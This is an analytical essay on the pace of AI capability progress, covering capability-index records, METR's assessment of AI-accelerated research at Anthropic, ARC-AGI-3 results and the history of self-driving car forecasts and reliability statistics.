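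OpenAI also handled the launch badly. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router, a program that decided whether a question needed a reasoning model or a faster one. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning, and that the router immediately failed. The company had to give paying users back their old models. The same article says that GPT-5 beat OpenAI's previous models on most of the reported benchmarks and made fewer things up, but these improvements got less attention.

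On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150.0, only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months before. A trend of 14 points a year predicts a gain of a little over 2 points in two months, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on the new, faster trend. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4. The table lists every model that set a new record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over the last record |
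|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | n/a |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (update) | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
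| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5's gain was about average for the ten steps. The two large gains came from o1-mini and o1, which together account for more than half of the total gain over GPT-4. If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5", the name would have marked a much more obvious improvement, and the August 2025 model would have been an unremarkable update. OpenAI had practically announced this in February 2025, when Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5 would combine the GPT and o-series models and include o3 (quoted in *GPT 5*, a timeline of news about the model).

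Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It could not use most ordinary benchmarks, because by 2025 models were scoring near the maximum on those where GPT-3 had done respectably. On METR's measure, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first increase took 34 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled about every 197 days and then about every 189 days. By this standard, GPT-5 was as big an advance as GPT-4 relative to the time it took. The fast progress after mid-2024 therefore partly made up for the slow year after GPT-4.

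People who followed the field closely saw this advance in ten stages, most of them small, while anyone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 saw it all at once. Many casual ChatGPT users were nearly in the latter position, because they had been using versions of GPT-4o, which never scored much above 129. In a subtitle, Wildeford called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". This may overstate what those users got at launch, since Epoch AI tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and the router often chose a faster model.

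Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that expectations led people to believe AI had hit a wall, and the scores support this. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5, which Obsolete considers useful as a proof of concept but not for much else, and companies soon put GPT-4 into their products. GPT-5, by contrast, followed models that were already useful. Critics were right that it was a small improvement on the models available in July 2025, but wrong to conclude from this that progress had slowed.

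### Whether the faster pace is temporary

There is a better argument for expecting a slowdown. In 2024 developers were spending very little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could increase it enormously without spending much more in total. Suppose that pretraining a model costs 100 units of computation:

| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase in total from the previous row |
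|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | n/a |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings a similar improvement, the first adds almost nothing to the budget, while the third requires a budget more than five times as large. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Critics therefore suggested that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 were a one-off, and that progress would return to roughly its old pace in 2026 or 2027.

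The period when reinforcement learning took relatively little computation may have been short. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about 10 per cent as much computation as its pretraining. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, it estimates a share between 10 per cent and the 100 per cent implied by a slide at the launch. Grok 4 nevertheless scored slightly below o3. This is consistent with extra reinforcement learning already producing smaller gains, but comparing two companies' models is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

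The ECI shows no slowdown up to the summer of 2026. The record score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which reached 162.5 in June 2026. Anthropic also reported a further break in its own trend with Claude Mythos Preview.

The second rate depends somewhat on the end date. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 in the data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, and counting the twelve weeks it had led by then lowers the rate to just under 12 points a year. But o1 had led for 98 days in 2024 and 2025, so a lead of that length was not unusual. Even the lower rate is well above the 6 to 8 points a year of the earlier period.

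METR's time horizon is less useful for this check, because the test was running out of tasks that were difficult for the best models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. An apparent slowdown on that measure could easily come from the test rather than the models.

The objection was therefore wrong about a return to the old pace by mid-2026, though it could still prove right later. Developers do not usually publish how they divide their computation, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers could still scale up reinforcement learning cheaply in 2026 or whether progress had come to depend on larger budgets and better methods.

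## Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's skill at finding security flaws alarmed many people, and the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic's system card, the technical report it publishes with each model, placed Mythos Preview well above the trend of its earlier models. In November METR, after eleven weeks of work inside the company, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because AI was helping with the research. That would be a second change of pace, soon after the one that came with reasoning models in 2024.

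### Two months of fast progress

Anthropic grades its models on its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In the system card, Anthropic fitted one line to the older models and a steeper one to the newer ones, and tried two places for the break:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
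|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows use the same scores. The steeper line covers about four and a half months if the break is at Opus 4.5, but only two if it is at Opus 4.6, and a single strong model can make a two-month line very steep. The lower ratio is therefore safer to quote, though it also depends heavily on Mythos Preview.

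The AI Impacts method puts Mythos Preview roughly four months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. That 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old rate, but it took two. These scores were read from the graph by eye. If each is off by up to a point, the lead could be between two and a half and five and a half months.

That lead is smaller than GPT-4's 16 months or o1-preview's six, partly because models were already improving faster by 2026. Before 2024, models normally gained 8 points a year, so an 8-point gain would have equalled a year of progress instead of six months.

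In April there was also only one data point showing faster progress, and AI Impacts waits for two in a row before it treats a faster pace as the new trend. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. This would be expected if the jump was specific to Mythos Preview, reportedly the first of a new class of models larger than Opus. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about where the record is heading, because it is a smaller model and didn't set a record.

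Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify behind the jump came from human research, not from AI. The people involved had told the company that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that it could offer little public evidence for this because the details of the research were sensitive. It also said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

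### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could look for that answer in data outsiders do not normally see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report of about 100 pages, based on work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

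Anthropic showed METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, measurements of its pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys and some of its forecasts. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Its estimate of the pace therefore rests on Anthropic's own scores.

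Three of the unreleased models were especially useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access. Public releases can lag the laboratory's best model by months, so anyone who relies on launches may notice a change of pace late or mistake a delayed release for a sudden advance.

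METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measurements of progress, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers that the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check why METR thinks AI caused the speed-up.

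### The estimate of 1.9

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the old rate was about 15.5 points a year, the new one is about 29. At the new rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it previously made in two.

The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

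That wide range illustrates Lewis's objection that the points on a capability scale may not represent equal improvements. If a point at the top of the AECI represented only 60 per cent as much improvement as one lower down, a rate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.1.

METR based its overall judgment on more than the AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes its conclusion somewhat more persuasive than if it had set out to find one.

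METR disclosed that one member of its team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes two years of progress possible in one. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version of the same report, and METR used that version's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators. Although 1.97 is less than two, "about two" would have been a much more informative description.

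In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed that threshold.

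### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace had doubled, then without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called the judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

AI mostly acted as an assistant. Researchers gave it experiments to program and run, then decided what to do with the results. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas. Staff saw early signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own, but it could not yet do the most important parts of model training without people.

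Measurements of this help are easy to misread. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In informal Slack polls in October, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

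METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. It had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that earlier research found people's answers to such questions badly calibrated (METR, 2026).

Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computing power to run it. In a simple model, overall progress rises as a power of researchers' productivity:

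speed of progress = (productivity)^ε

Both quantities are multiples of what they would be without AI. The exponent ε is below 1 because progress also needs computing power. In the spring, when staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about a fortyfold increase in productivity, which implies an ε of about 0.19. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, which implies an ε of about 0.40.

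| Gain in productivity | Speed of progress if ε = 0.19 | Speed of progress if ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 4.4 |

If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, it multiplied that pace by about 1.7. That would require a 15-fold gain in productivity at the lower value of the exponent ε, close to what staff reported, but less than a fourfold gain would be enough at the higher value. The poll therefore can't confirm or contradict METR's estimate unless someone can measure ε separately.

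The timing only partly fits the AI explanation. Rodriguez notes that the scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around the time Claude could first write code unaided for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic said that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. So if METR is right, scores rose along a roughly straight line for a year while AI replaced something else as the main cause. That could happen if the effect of a one-off improvement faded as AI's help grew, but the public scores cannot show whether it did.

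METR was confident that computing power did not explain the change of pace, because the amount Anthropic used to train its models was growing no faster than before. Hiring is harder to dismiss. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

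In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding about training, because money also buys researchers, data and computing power for experiments. AI may also have contributed to the acceleration, since some of the extra spending may have paid for AI that helped with the research.

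### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

The public scores also don't show how much of the gain was a lasting change of pace. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for that jump, the slope since then is only about 1.4 times the old one.

A rough calculation shows how much the jump matters. Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in two months, about 5.4 more than the 2.6 expected from the old trend. METR's fitted rate gives a gain of about 29 points in a year. If 5.4 of those points came from a one-off jump, the other 24 amount to about 1.5 times the old rate.

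A one-time jump, followed by a return to progress of 15 or 16 points a year, fits the data less well. Based on the public models alone, thezvi considers it valid, though doubtful, to claim that the only change was a step at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models are evidence against that claim because they kept improving too fast to fit it. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated change in slope from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

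dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a steeper slope matches the scores quite well. The slope is then 1.63 times the old one. If the change of slope comes ten weeks after employees first got Mythos Preview, to allow time for its help to affect later models, the figure is 1.69.

The smaller models are another reason to doubt that size alone explains the rise in scores. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent scores of the rest rose at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. If only larger training runs had raised the scores, the smaller models should have stayed near their old trend. But Anthropic may have trained them partly on the output of Mythos models, a technique called distillation, which would let them catch up quickly but not sustain that pace. The two trends cannot both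 continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones.

These readings make different predictions. With an old rate of 15.5 points a year, the expected gains over the next year are:

| Reading | Slope compared with the old one | Expected gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump only | 1.0 | 15 to 16 points |
| Jump and a moderately steeper slope (Ord) | 1.4 | 22 points |
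| Jump and a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 to 1.69 | 25 to 26 points |
| Steeper slope without a jump (METR's main fit) | 1.9 | 29 points |
| AI-assisted research that keeps feeding on itself | 1.9 and rising | More than 29 points |

Ord's reading and METR's differ by about 4 points after six months. Epoch AI's interval for o1-preview alone was 7 points wide, so it will probably take at least a year of further models to tell which reading is right. If Anthropic introduces another, larger class of models in that time, the one-off effect of that class could again look like a steeper slope.

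The last row depends on a feedback loop in which better models help researchers produce the next model sooner, and that model then helps even more. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in the result. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that rate. If so, progress was still accelerating, which the single straight line since October 2025 does not show.

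Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, argues that Ord's objection misses the main grounds for METR's conclusion, because the benchmark scores were only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason for readers to give METR's estimate some weight, but it does not help them choose between 1.4 and 1.9, because they cannot see how the redacted evidence would differ if Ord were right.

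### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Another explanation is that Anthropic's progress was slow before October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the rate since then was only 1.4 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or its scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

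Naam favours the idea that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. In the simplest version, the speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's pace should fall back to the industry's. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the whole field will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company that started later would reach that point later.

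The catch-up explanation has two problems. Before the break, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15.5 points a year, almost the same as the rate Epoch AI found for the industry after the speed-up of 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the match may be a coincidence, but Anthropic does not seem to have missed the speed-up entirely. Also, Anthropic had no one left to catch up with after Claude Fable 5 took the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, yet the scores of its unreleased models continued to rise quickly until October.

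The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

Anthropic's pace had increased, but judging by Epoch AI's index, progress in the best released models across the industry had not yet sped up much. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 on the index, 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. The record had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate it would have gone from GPT-5's 150 to about 165 by then. Astra was therefore less than two months ahead of that trend.

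An acceleration may show up late in released models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, stresses that the companies have stronger models in house, and that the acceleration is visible only when those are included. But the trend in released models has always excluded unreleased ones, so leaving them out would hide an acceleration only if the delay between training and release had grown, or if the acceleration was too recent to appear in released models.

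An industry's total growth can also accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the overall growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's.

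Suppose one company's revenue starts at 10 and multiplies by 3.5 each year, while another's starts at 1 and multiplies by 10. Their combined revenue multiplies by 4.1 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although each company grows at a constant rate. Similarly, the record score on a capability index can start to rise faster when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

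### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives a very different impression of the pace of progress in 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent on another that uses memory features OpenAI designed. Only the Standard result can be compared with the score of 0.5 per cent.

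A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months looks like a discontinuity. But ARC-AGI-3 was new, so nobody knows how fast models had been improving at it before March, and a score near zero hides most earlier progress. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI offers a rough way to compare gains at different levels. It converts a score into the logarithm of its ratio to the marks that the model missed:

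| Result | Score | log(score / marks missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The last column rose by about 1.1 a month between March and July, and by about 1.0 a month between July and September. On this scale, progress was fast but steady, and no single model stood out. Three results from two companies are far too few to establish a trend, and a small error in the 0.5 per cent score would noticeably change the first rate. But the results show how steady improvement can take models from failing nearly all of a test to passing most of it within half a year.

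Changing the harness added about 6.4 on the same scale, slightly more than the whole improvement in models since March. Scores so close to 100 per cent exaggerate the difference, which would have been 4.1 if the final score had been 99.0 instead of 99.9 per cent. Still, comparing the March score directly with the 99.9 per cent would count a change in the software around the model as progress in the model. Users benefit from either, but judging how suddenly models improve requires keeping the harness fixed.

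### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

Naam objects that none of these scores reflects what AI can do in real research. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its researchers' AI agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI published an update in November. From these, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

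METR's benchmark suggests much longer times. Its 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was already about four hours. Naam extends these results to newer models using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. This gives estimates of roughly nine hours at OpenAI, which is 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours at Google, which is 41 times the real figure.

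Much of this gap probably arises because METR bases its task times on newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on some repair jobs. OpenAI's researchers presumably judge a task's length by how long it would take them. Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained at OpenAI and four at Google. If the difference were 18 times, both factors would fall to about two.

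A fixed conversion of this kind affects the level but not the growth. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap was widening. This is stronger evidence against a general acceleration, because it concerns the kind of work that is supposed to be speeding up AI research. However, it covers only a few months, and researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same nominal length. The success rate could then stay flat while the agents became more useful.

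Whether AI is ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depends on the measure. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of research only in early 2027, so METR's finding puts the world a few months ahead of it. By Naam's comparison, however, the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI could do in late 2026 by more than a hundred times. If both are right, AI can double the pace of benchmark progress at a laboratory while still failing at many tasks that take the laboratory's researchers less than an hour.

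This is more plausible than it sounds, because an agent that completes thousands of short tasks cheaply can let researchers run far more experiments, even if they have to check its work and decide what to try next. But it also means that a doubling of progress on the AECI does not imply that people can safely hand over work twice as long. METR limits its own estimate to well-specified tasks and does not know how far the acceleration extends to vaguer ones.

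Benchmarks can also miss real-world progress. METR points out that scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The tests were probably too easy or too narrow to show the improvement.

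## Promised dates and slow delivery in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a well-known precedent for the gap that Naam found between benchmark scores and real research tasks. They gave impressive demonstrations many years before anyone could pay for a ride in one, and people who doubt the promises made for language models often cite them. The history of self-driving cars includes sudden advances as well as missed deadlines.

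In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. The best distance had risen about 18-fold, an increase capped by the length of the course. In November 2007 DARPA held the contest on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws among other cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the 60-mile course.

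Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and began its own project in 2009. The project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of the Google project's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the drive was perfect and that he thought the technology was very close.

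### Forecasts and outcomes

Many people in the industry thought the same, and some of them gave dates.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford: robotaxis in large numbers | 2016 | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
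| Lyft: most of its rides will be in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors: Cruise robotaxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024 |
| Waymo: enough new Jaguars for a million trips a day | 2018 | Early 2020s | About 71,000 trips a day in 2026 |
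| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla launched a small service in June 2025, with a monitor in each car |

These are the famous forecasts, which overrepresent failures. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2016 that the wait might be three years in some places and thirty in others, and his forecast has held up well so far.

Even Waymo, the most successful of these companies, was late. In November 2017 it began testing cars in a suburb of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and said members of the public would ride in them within months. The paid service it launched in December 2018 still had safety drivers. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to everyone in the service area until almost two years after that.

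Cruise was running a driverless service when, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

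### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

In May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. In 2026 it was giving more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts Waymo in 15 US cities at the end of October. The city total depends a little on what counts as a city. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret (Herger, 2026), but it had about 2,500 cars in late 2025.

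Waymo is still missing its dates. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said new investment would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. By the end of October, it had added about nine.

The best public data come from California, where companies must report to a regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier, but only 8 per cent above the previous peak in April. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger.

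Driverless rides are not yet a good business either. Alphabet's division for smaller ventures, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Hong's figures include the division's other companies, so they don't show exactly how much Waymo lost.

Tesla is several years behind. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in July 2025 that it would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of that year. At that point it had small services in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with human supervisors in the cars. In January 2026 he announced the first rides in Austin with no monitor in the car. Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis* quotes a report that another Tesla was following each of these cars. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* says Tesla had not explained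 the second car's purpose, though presumably somebody in it could intervene.

Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, cautiously reports that the Austin fleet seemed to be driving itself by August. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, gives Tesla's own count of its unsupervised driving, which rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. That is roughly 16,000 miles a day, compared with about 360,000 a day for Waymo in California alone.

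### Why a perfect ride proves little

Karpathy's 2014 ride could have gone perfectly even if the car was thousands of times too dangerous to sell. The table shows what a passenger would notice on a ten-mile ride, and what a company would face if its cars drove as much as Waymo's do in California. It assumes that failures happen at random, where a failure is anything that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in.

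| Average miles between failures | Chance of a perfect ten-mile ride | Failures a day in 360,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 36,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 360 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 36 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.36 |

A self-driving car that fails about once every 100 miles will usually impress a visitor, because it has a 90 per cent chance of completing a ten-mile ride without a failure. American drivers have about one reported injury every 1.3 million miles, so if every failure hurt somebody, the car would need to become 13,000 times more reliable to match them. A passenger would notice little of that improvement, since the chance of a ride without a failure would only rise to almost 100 per cent. The company could also choose the route and the weather for its demonstration.

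A demonstration can therefore look like a jump when the car has only passed the point where most short rides go well. Work after that point produces nothing that looks new to a visitor, so someone who saw one good ride in 2014 and another in 2019 could reasonably have thought that progress had stopped.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and a safety claim about them needs far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how much. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), ask how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers:

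n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of doing so. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

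By the same reasoning, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles if the fleet has one death and about 578 million if it has two. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. They were right about the fleets of the time, since Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own in six years. At its recent pace in California, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in just over two years, though the 8.8 billion miles would still take 66 years. But it reached that pace by carrying passengers, so the public had to accept the cars before this kind of proof about deaths could exist.

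### Rare situations and the march of nines

Karpathy describes the work between demonstration and product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. His rule of thumb is that each nine takes about the same amount of work, although the first is enough for a demonstration.

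The reason is that the remaining failures come from ever rarer situations. Suppose that a car handles ordinary traffic but fails in 80 unusual situations, such as a police officer waving it through a red light. The situations fall into four groups of 20:

| Each situation arises once in | Number of situations | Failures per million miles | Miles needed to see each about ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
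| 1,000 miles | 20 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 miles | 20 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 20 | 200 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 miles | 20 | 20 | 10 million |

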